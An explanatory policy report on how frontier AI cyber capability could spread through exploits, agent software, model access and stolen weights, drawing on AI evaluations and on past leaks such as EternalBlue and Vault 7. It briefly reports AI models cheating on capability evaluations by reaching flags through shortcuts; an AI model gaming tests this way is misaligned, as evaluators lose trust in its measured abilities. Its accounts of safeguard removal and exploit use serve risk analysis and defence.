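# How offensive cyber capability could spread from competing AI labs

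## What offensive cyber capability is and how it can spread

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems and read, alter or disable what is there. Intelligence services use it to spy, criminals use it to steal and extort, and security firms use it to find weaknesses so their clients can fix them before someone else finds them. For decades it depended on a fairly small number of skilled people. The most advanced AI models can now do much of the same work, and the frontier labs that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to release stronger ones.

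Many attacks start from a vulnerability, which is a flaw that could let an attacker make software or hardware do something it should not. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed, or an exploit that relies on one. A patch is a fix issued by the maker.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes recent tests that the security company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. The model found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source database that lets an outsider corrupt the program's working memory. It was a zero-day, because nobody responsible for the database knew of it. The model then wrote an exploit that ran its own commands on the database server. Irregular is disclosing the flaws found in these tests to the parties responsible, and has withheld the details because some flaws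 may still be present in systems in use. Normally, the database's maintainers would now reproduce the fault, correct the code and release a patch, which every organisation running the database would then have to install. Until an organisation installs the patch, its copy remains vulnerable, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone may download, change and run an open-weight model. A developer can safeguard a closed model by training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users send, monitoring use and banning accounts. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, only the training to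 refuse remains, and further training can remove it.

### Why labs acquire offensive ability without aiming at it

Looking for vulnerabilities mostly involves reading code closely and working out how a program will handle unexpected input. Writing an exploit is programming, with a lot of testing and starting over. A lab that trains a model to write software, correct its own mistakes and work on a task for hours is therefore also teaching it most of the skills an attacker needs.

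The measurements fit this account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared progress in hacking and software engineering in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The length of hacking task that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For software engineering in general, results from the research non-profit METR implied a doubling every 4.2 months. Like programming, hacking also suits AI models because they can check their own work by seeing whether an exploit runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that extra computing effort helps most in fields of this kind.

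A lab that left security out of its training would probably still produce a model with a good part of the hacking skill. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026, as a general-purpose language model. Some labs may well train for security on purpose, however, and two curves rising together do not prove that labs leave it out.

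Labs also have a reason to keep the skill, because the search that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's maker find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, holds that its member firms must weigh this benefit to defenders when they decide on safeguards. The benefit is already large. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), credited AI with speeding up both the discovery and repair of flaws, and said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But his colleague Dave Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

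### How evaluators measure it, and where it stands

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small self-contained system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The tasks have four grades of difficulty, and the hardest requires skills that typically take a human more than ten years to acquire, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete a task at that grade before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos that Anthropic announced, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

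AISI also uses tasks of this type to estimate each model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models of each period. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold at the older rate and 5.9-fold at the newer one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed it closely, were well above even the faster curve, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend.

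These estimates are rough. Only six tasks in the suite would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite can no longer show where such a model's limit lies. For most of the tasks, AISI used expert guesses of how long a human would take instead of measurements. The estimates also depend heavily on how much computing effort the evaluators allow. AISI counts this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and had capped each attempt at 2.5 million for comparison. When it raised the cap to 50 million, the horizon of the best models went from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. A well-funded attacker would have no reason to stay within the lower cap. Cheating, on the other hand, may inflate the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations,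 and a model that reaches the flag by a shortcut has not demonstrated the skill the task tests.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps. To test whether a model can complete a multi-step attack on its own, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network; the attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" adds industrial control equipment. The designers planted a route for the attacker to find in both ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes another range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route.

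| Cyber range | Model | Runs that completed the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

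OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, comes close to finishing The Last Ones, according to the news site The Decoder, but it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. These results give some idea of how much harder the Zero Energy range is than The Last Ones, and of how much OpenAI's models improved in a few months. The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

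The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists most fully. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, like an intruder who already has a foothold. The network had automated controls but no security staff watching it, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have gone unnoticed. Irregular's tests offer a hint, since GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly everything Irregular tried but scored 52% to Sol's 51% on tasks that test evasion. If that holds more widely, an alert security team is still a serious obstacle. AISI has not yet run other labs' models on Zero Energy, so the table can't be used to rank the labs.

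All these tests mix two abilities, finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, separates them. To assess exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

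The evidence on finding flaws was much weaker, partly because the best models were already near the top of every public benchmark. Epoch AI looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 large organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the rise, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage to organisations securing their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos Preview found one more vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

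Irregular's later results suggest that discovery has also improved. Its FrontierCyber suite tests models on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. This is a better comparison than a count of reported flaws because both models faced the same targets, although some challenges can be solved with vulnerabilities that are already public. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, and Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra's ability did not extend to fully hardened targets.

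OpenAI nevertheless gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", which none of its models had reached before. The two verdicts are compatible. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of end-to-end attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI regards Zero Energy as support for the rating, mainly under the second criterion. Whether a model qualifies depends heavily on what "hardened" means, since the word can describe a well-configured office network or a system built to resist a foreign intelligence service.

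### Five things that can spread

To say that this capability could leak is ambiguous, because at least five different things could leave a lab.

A single finding is the knowledge that a particular program has a particular flaw. Anyone who learns of it can easily pass it on, and nobody can take it back, but it loses value as users patch the program.

A working exploit is a file or a set of instructions. Anyone who obtains it can copy it for free and use it with far less skill than it took to write. Its owner cannot take it back once others have it, though it gradually stops working as systems are patched.

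The software that lets a model act as an agent gives the model tools, divides up the job and returns the results of each step. It is ordinary code, so anyone with a copy can reproduce it at almost no cost, and no one can withdraw the copies. Patches don't make it obsolete, but it is useless without a model.

An account holder can share or resell access to a model for roughly the price of the usage. Access is the only one of the five that a developer can revoke, as long as the developer notices the misuse. Cutting off a user does not undo the exploits that user has already made. Anthropic relied on this kind of control when it limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

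A model's weights are files that anyone with sufficient access to the lab's systems could copy for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train, although running them takes expensive hardware. The lab cannot recall a copy, and whoever holds one can keep finding new vulnerabilities long after the old ones are patched.

Agent software and access to models are already circulating among criminals. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers combined agent software that security firms had built for authorised mock attacks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The Decoder reported that a full-length cyber range run cost AISI $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. According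 to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The incidents are therefore fairly good evidence that criminals will use whatever they can get, but poor evidence that they have obtained the sort of ability the Astra models showed on Zero Energy.

Each of the five can reach a new holder by deliberate transfer, theft or independent development. In a deliberate transfer, a lab publishes weights or gives a customer access, or a researcher sells an exploit. In a theft, an intruder or an employee takes what the owner meant to keep. Independent development requires no contact with the original holder. A second researcher may find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery, or another company may train a model of similar strength. Open-weight models already perform on AISI's cyber tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Some cases fit more than one category. In distillation,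 for example, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's, using access the rival granted to acquire abilities the rival did not mean to give away.

The route by which capability spreads matters because each defence works against only some routes. Strong security for a model's weights does not stop a competitor from training its own model, and careful vetting of customers does not stop an employee from copying files. Which routes are likely to bring frontier cyber capability to criminals and hostile states, and how soon? How far can labs slow them by protecting weights, restricting access and sharing information with their rivals?

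## Government hacking tools that leaked, and what followed

Intelligence agencies have built and stored exploits for decades, and some have lost control of them. These losses are the closest thing to a historical record of how offensive cyber capability spreads from the organisation that developed it. The leaks involved exploits and other hacking tools rather than AI models, but they show how quickly other attackers use leaked tools and how much damage they can do with them.

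### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

The most damaging case began at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and networks. Its tools included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in an old file-sharing feature of Windows. An attacker could use it to run any program on a vulnerable computer with the highest level of control, without the user clicking on anything.

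EternalBlue was a National Security Agency (NSA) exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its history from public reporting. NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The agency had it by 2012 at the latest and used it for at least five years in espionage and counterterrorism. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before Microsoft fixed the flaw.

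A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and many other NSA tools. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021) reports that the group first appeared on 12 August 2016, when it invited the public to bid for the tools. Over the following months it released some and offered others for sale. Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the NSA. Fortune (2017) reported that many people believed the group was a front for the Russian government, but that is also unproven.

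The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue for anyone to download, and two major attacks followed.

| Event | Date in 2017 | Days since the patch | Days since the release |
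|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft releases the patch | 14 March | 0 | |
| The Shadow Brokers release EternalBlue | 14 April | 31 | 0 |
| WannaCry begins | 12 May | 59 | 28 |
| NotPetya begins | 27 June | 105 | 74 |

Most of the other exploits in the April release also relied on flaws that Microsoft had already fixed. Security Affairs' *Microsoft says it has fixed exploits leaked by Shadow Brokers in March* reproduces the company's list, which dates one fix to 2010 and another to before the release of Windows Vista. Attackers could therefore use these exploits only against out-of-date computers, of which there were a great many.

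### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. North Korean hackers built it, apparently to raise money. Each infected computer searched its own network and the internet for vulnerable machines and used EternalBlue to infect them. The worm then encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom, which very few people paid.

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. It would have infected many more without its kill switch. Before encrypting anything, the program checked whether a certain nonsensical web address led to a live page, and it stopped if so. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed sharply. The security firm Kryptos Logic claimed that this prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The kill switch, a mistake by the attackers,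 probably did more to limit the harm than any defence the victims had in place.

Russian state hackers launched NotPetya against Ukraine. They first compromised an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. From there the worm spread within each organisation's network, using EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit called EternalRomance. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their files. The worm spread abroad through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data, but was saved by a backup server in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline.

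Halstead and Righetti estimate that about 670,000 computers were infected in total. That number is less reliable than it looks because it relies on an anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, which he based on the cases he had personally worked on.

Both attacks came after a fix existed, so slow patching was part of the cause. Slow patching mattered most for WannaCry, which had few ways to spread to a patched computer. NotPetya could also collect passwords from an infected machine's memory and use them to log in to others, including patched ones, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole network that was otherwise up to date. The version of Windows also mattered. Microsoft knew of no WannaCry infection on Windows 10, its newest system at the time, and most victims were running Windows 7.

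Estimates of the damage from NotPetya vary widely. The most careful one that Halstead and Righetti review comes from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), who added up the losses that eight large firms reported, about $1.8 billion, and then compared those firms' suppliers and customers with similar companies without those ties. The customers lost a further $7.3 billion in revenue. The total of $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company. It may also be too high, because some of the lost sales probably went to competitors or came back later. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion.

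They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's cost, so they made their own, of $1 billion to $4 billion. The lower figure scales up what the attack cost English hospitals. The upper one assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, although WannaCry did less damage to the machines it reached. Itkin and Cohen put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars but don't explain how they arrived at that figure. Even the higher estimates may well understate the damage the exploit made possible, because WannaCry had a kill switch and NotPetya focused on one country.

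### Whether exploits were the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. Building a worm like these takes a very powerful exploit and a lot of other work. In April 2017 the leak made such an exploit freely available, while the rest of the work stayed as hard as before. If destructive worms then appeared after years without any, a shortage of such exploits had probably been holding attackers back.

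They call the scarce ingredient an "elite exploit". It must run the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator privileges, require no action by the victim, and work on more than 10 million systems. Their main evidence is a list of major worm attacks from 1998 to 2023 compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer. Before 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms, several of which reached millions of computers, so plenty of people were willing to do it. Microsoft and others then improved their security, and the attacks became rare. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only two on the list after 2009, and both used exploits from the same leak.

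The other components seem to have been much easier to get. A comparable program for encrypting or wiping files now sells for about $1,000, and the remaining software was free. On 9 February 2017, before the leak, researchers found a test version of WannaCry that could not yet spread by itself. The leak supplied the means for later versions to do so. About a month after the leak, another worm, EternalRocks, appeared, using seven of the NSA's tools. It did no deliberate damage, and its author withdrew it after press attention.

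The case that the public release helped NotPetya is weaker. Its developers had started work in December 2016, and they may have had the NSA's exploits by February, two months before the release. If so, the release gave them nothing new, although they may have benefited from the original theft.

Even North Korea may have had comparable exploits but saved them for espionage, since using one in a conspicuous attack would reveal it to defenders. Halstead and Righetti consider this possibility and do not rule it out. EternalBlue was already public and patched, so using it gave away no secret. Such exploits were scarce either way, but in this case they were scarce because states had better uses for them. A larger supply would then have let capable states attack without giving up exploits they needed for espionage, but it would not have made new attackers capable.

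Criminals and lone hackers far outnumber state hacking teams and could download the same files, yet none of them released a worm as damaging as WannaCry in the weeks that followed. Even North Korea's state-backed hackers made many errors in their code. Turning a first-rate exploit into a working worm before most computers were patched was apparently too hard for less skilled groups. Some criminals may also have had no interest in releasing a worm, because they could usually make more money by choosing victims who would pay.

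The two attacks were 46 days apart and drew on the same leak, so they are closer to one observation than two. They support the claim that a leaked exploit can quickly enable a capable state to do enormous damage, but they are much weaker evidence of what a moderately skilled criminal would do with the same exploit.

#### How bad it could have been

Without the kill switch, and with no patch available, WannaCry could have been far worse. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They reached that figure by comparing several rough methods:

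- WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Two more hours at that pace would have brought the damage to $6 billion. Thirteen more would have infected every vulnerable computer and cost $3.9 trillion.
- If NotPetya had cost the whole world the same share of GDP that the minister claimed for Ukraine, the bill would have been $408 billion.
- A Ukrainian official said that the worm had destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share worldwide would be 100 million machines. At the assumed $500 each, replacing them would cost $50 billion, though the study gives the result as $25 billion.
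- The insurer Lloyd's modelled three similar attacks in 2019, with losses between $85 billion and $193 billion.

The highest figures are the least believable. Companies would have started disconnecting machines long before the thirteenth hour, and a firm that has already stopped work loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The paper gives the most weight to the Lloyd's scenarios, although the malware in them spreads by email and Lloyd's did not fully explain its calculations. The estimate is for a worm released in 2017. Security has improved since, and the paper's range for a worm released today is $10 billion to about $150 billion.

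#### What it suggests about AI

The study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a small group of security experts and people with strong forecasting records about what would happen if AI made elite exploits easy to develop. Respondents imagined an AI model that anyone could download without safeguards, and that enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. In this scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 roughly tripled.

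Most respondents thought the risk would be lower if the developer kept the weights and added safeguards, or gave defenders the model four months early. They disagreed about how much lower. Several doubted that four months was long enough, and they expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

Only 21 people answered the first round and 17 the second, so the estimates are uncertain. They are also dated, because the survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. The median expert then did not expect AI to reach the imagined level until 2031. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would reach that level if released openly without safeguards. If AI also helped with the rest of the worm, as they think likely, it would reduce the difficulty that seems to have held criminals back in 2017.

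A worm might not need an elite exploit. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) describes a prototype from a University of Toronto team led by Nicolas Papernot, which spread across a test network without human help. The team says that such a program could target any known flaw. An attacker could then rely on whatever each organisation had failed to patch, instead of one exploit that works nearly everywhere. The GovAI study deliberately excluded worms that rewrite themselves from its model. Results from a test network may not carry over to the internet, but they are a reason to watch more than the supply of elite exploits.

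### Vault 7: an insider at the CIA

On 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft's patch, the publishing group WikiLeaks announced that it had CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen them in spring 2016, taking between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. The range is wide because the agency had recorded so little about its own network. In 2022, a jury convicted a former CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, of the theft.

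The tools were on a network that the CIA's hacking unit used to develop software. The task force called security there "woefully lax". Staff shared administrator passwords, almost any user could reach most of the sensitive tools, and nothing effective prevented people from copying files to removable drives. Old data stayed available indefinitely. The unit had not installed software to monitor what users did, and it had no plan for limiting the damage if its tools became public. The network had nonetheless passed the agency's certification and met every requirement in force at the time.

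The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks made it public. The task force admitted that the agency might still not have known if the thief had instead given the files to a hostile state, which would have kept quiet about them. This is probably the most uncomfortable finding for anyone else who stores valuable files, because an organisation that does not monitor its network cannot assume it is safe just because it knows of no thefts.

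No attack on the scale of WannaCry followed, perhaps partly because WikiLeaks mostly published manuals and internal documents, with only limited source code. The leak mainly harmed the CIA's own work. The agency had to shut down some operations, and foreign adversaries learned about its techniques, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*.

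The thief probably did not get everything. The finished versions of the tools were in a separate "Gold folder", and the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. The folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older material when newer, more usable versions were in the folder. Fairly ordinary internal barriers therefore seem to have kept the most valuable files from being stolen, even on a badly run network.

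The task force recommended separating zero-day exploits from other material and limiting access to people who needed it for their work. It also found that the agency had missed warning signs about someone with access, partly because its security, medical and personnel offices did not share what they knew. According to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, the review became public only because it was used as evidence in a court case, and Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt.

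### Hacking Team: a breach at a private supplier

Governments also buy hacking tools, which can leak from the companies that supply them. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies around the world. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal data, including emails, source code and working zero-day exploits for Adobe Flash, a program then common in web browsers.

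Criminals adopted the first of the Flash exploits almost at once. They were already using exploit kits, ready-made packages that try a series of exploits on anyone who visits a compromised website, and the kits' makers only had to add one more. Adobe released a patch within days, but the exploit was already in use. Researchers soon found more Flash exploits in the same data, and Adobe had to fix those flaws too.

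Reuse was much faster here than after the Shadow Brokers' release, which WannaCry followed 28 days later. One probable reason is that the Flash exploits had no patch when they became public, so attackers gained most by moving immediately. Another is that they suited an existing criminal business, whereas EternalBlue was most valuable to someone prepared to build a worm around it. Adobe's quick patches limited the harm, and they were possible because the leak was public and Adobe could read it too. Software makers get no such warning when an employee secretly sells a company's exploits, as happened later at the supplier Trenchant.

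### Tools captured in use

An agency can also lose an exploit without being breached. Using the exploit requires sending it to someone else's computer, and a skilled target may notice it and keep a copy.

*Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, describes an espionage group that was attacking targets with NSA tools from 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers' main release. The report does not name any countries, but CBS News linked the group to China. The group used a variant of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that keeps access to a computer open after a break-in. It installed the variant with its own exploit tool, which relied on two Windows flaws. The NSA's exploits also used one of these flaws. The other was a zero-day that Microsoft did not learn of until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

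Symantec thought it most likely that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. It found less evidence for theft from a poorly protected server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing these tools, which suggests that it had obtained only a few pieces. Its version of DoublePulsar also differed from the one that later leaked.

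The known victims were in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam. The damage was limited mainly because Buckeye wanted to steal information quietly, and a worm would have exposed its tools. The group seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone was still using its tools in September 2018. The newest copy that Symantec found dated from March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw.

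Jian is a clearer case because the copyists seem to have had the original files. The exploit gives someone with limited access to a Windows computer full control of it. Microsoft had attributed it to APT31, another Chinese group. Itkin and Cohen, researchers at the security company Check Point, noticed an unusual table of settings in Jian and searched for other programs with the same table. The matches were NSA tools from the Shadow Brokers' release. APT31 had copied an NSA exploit in 2014, the year after the earliest known version of the original, and had used the copy since at least 2015.

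Check Point's *Jian* gives three ways APT31 could have obtained the exploit: by capturing it when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, by capturing it when the NSA attacked a third party whose network APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own attack infrastructure. The group kept its copy for more than two years, until the defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected it and told Microsoft, which patched the flaw in March 2017. Lockheed Martin's involvement suggests that the copy may have been used against an American target.

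Researchers could recognise both tools only because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Most government exploits have no published copy to compare against, so other captures may well have gone unidentified. Holders of secret exploits cannot fully protect them by securing their own networks, because every use risks giving the exploit away.

### The decision to keep a flaw secret

In all these cases a government or its supplier knew about a flaw and did not tell the software's maker. The United States makes that choice through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to officials from across the government, some responsible for intelligence and law enforcement, others for protecting networks or commerce. They consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely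 someone else is to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for spying, then decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret. The current rules, which the government published in November 2017 after the two worms, require officials to reconsider each secret flaw every year.

The argument over EternalBlue started on the day it was released. The national security blog emptywheel (2017) pointed out that the NSA had at least 96 days to warn Microsoft about the files. Microsoft at first said that only reporters had contacted it about the release. It then announced that it had already patched nearly all the flaws, and emptywheel concluded that the NSA probably had warned it. After that, the dispute was mostly about why the NSA had waited until its files were stolen to warn Microsoft.

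Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, defended the NSA in comments reported in International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, saying it had identified a risk and told Microsoft, which released a patch. But the same article faulted the NSA for not telling the public how dangerous the flaw was. The criticism is fair because a blunt warning in March might have persuaded more organisations to prioritise that patch. The agency's staff also seem to have understood the danger. A former NSA worker, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, said that if a target had turned the exploit on the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

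Earlier disclosure would probably have prevented much of the damage. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, most organisations would have had years to install the fix, instead of 59 days, and many of the vulnerable machines would have been replaced by 2017. Some would still have remained unpatched, and the patch would have pointed attackers to the flaw. The United States would also have given up five years of intelligence, whose value outsiders cannot judge. The process for deciding whether to keep a flaw does nothing to secure the exploits an agency stores, which both the NSA and the CIA failed to do.

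Buckeye's attacks make the case for disclosure much stronger. Officials who keep a flaw secret are counting on nobody else finding it soon, but Buckeye, a foreign group, was already using one of the flaws behind EternalRomance by March 2016. If the NSA had told Microsoft about it before then, Buckeye's victims would have had a chance to protect themselves. It is not publicly known whether the agency was aware of the group.

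AI makes it riskier for an agency to keep a flaw secret. Daniel (2026) argues in *After the Flood* that the coming wave of flaws found with AI requires changes to the process. When finding such a flaw took a skilled team most of a year, as EternalBlue did, an agency could reasonably hope that no one else would find it for a while. That hope is much harder to justify when rival governments, criminals and the software's own maker can use capable models to search the same code.

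## Exploit brokers and the insider who sold to one

The NSA built EternalBlue itself, but many agencies buy at least some of their exploits. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why agencies don't share them instead. The NSA wants its exploits to stay secret for years, so it is reluctant to lend them to the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court. Smaller agencies lack the staff to develop their own. Agencies therefore buy from private firms, and each firm is another place exploits can leak from.

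### How the market works

The person who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker, often for a reward called a bug bounty. That person can instead write an exploit and sell it to an exploit broker, a firm that buys and resells exploits. Brokers usually sell to government agencies or their contractors, as 9to5Mac reports of Zerodium and Crowdfense. Some companies, including Trenchant, employ their own researchers and sell directly to governments.

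Unlike a software maker, which buys a flaw to fix it, a broker's customer wants the flaw to stay unfixed, so most of what the finder sells is secrecy. Zerodium accepted only original, previously unreported research, according to Threatpost, and government buyers generally insist on exclusivity. Each additional user of an exploit increases the chance that a target will notice it, as the NSA's targets apparently did.

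The two sides also have little reason to trust each other. A buyer cannot be sure that an exploit works without testing it, and a seller who hands it over for testing has already given it away. An exploit that works today may also fail next month if the software's maker patches the flaw. Brokers therefore pay in stages, first when they have confirmed that the exploit works and then for as long as it keeps working. Exodus Intelligence, another broker, offered finders a bonus for each quarter that a flaw stayed secret, according to Fortune (2016). A finder paid this way loses money by talking about the flaw or selling it twice.

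Many contracts also require the seller to update the exploit when the software changes. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) argues that governments are paying for continued access to a type of device, and that the exploit is only the current means of getting it. Ellis also cites two former brokers who put their commission at about 15% to 17%, so most of the price probably goes to the finder.

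### What price lists show

Some brokers advertise the most they will pay. The highest offers are for breaking into phones, which usually takes a chain of several exploits used in sequence. A "zero-click" chain works without any action by the victim. The figures below come from Kerner's *Escalating Value of iOS Bug Bounties Hits $2M Threshold* (2019), SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers Up to $2.5 Million for Android Exploits* and *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*, and Kim Zetter's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

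| Date | Broker | Target | Highest advertised price |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone | $2 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click | $2.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android | $3 million |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Mobile phones | $20 million |
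| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phones, zero-click by text message | $9 million |

Offers rose less steadily than the table suggests. Fortune reported that Zerodium had halved its original $1 million offer to $500,000 by August 2016, and a month later the company tripled it to $1.5 million. Even excluding Operation Zero's $20 million, the highest offer rose ninefold between 2015 and 2024, probably because phones became harder to break into, demand grew, or both.

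These are advertised prices, however, and very few submissions qualify for the maximum. Zerodium's offers in January 2019 started at $2,000. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which separates documented sales from advertised prices, estimates that brokers have historically paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximums. Advertised prices can also be lower than what buyers actually pay. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU (2019), thought that buyers without public lists might pay more, and Operation Zero's head told TechCrunch that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than the prices on their outdated lists, according to SecurityWeek. He had an interest in how his own $20 million offer compared with theirs, but lists that go years without an update are a poor guide to current prices.

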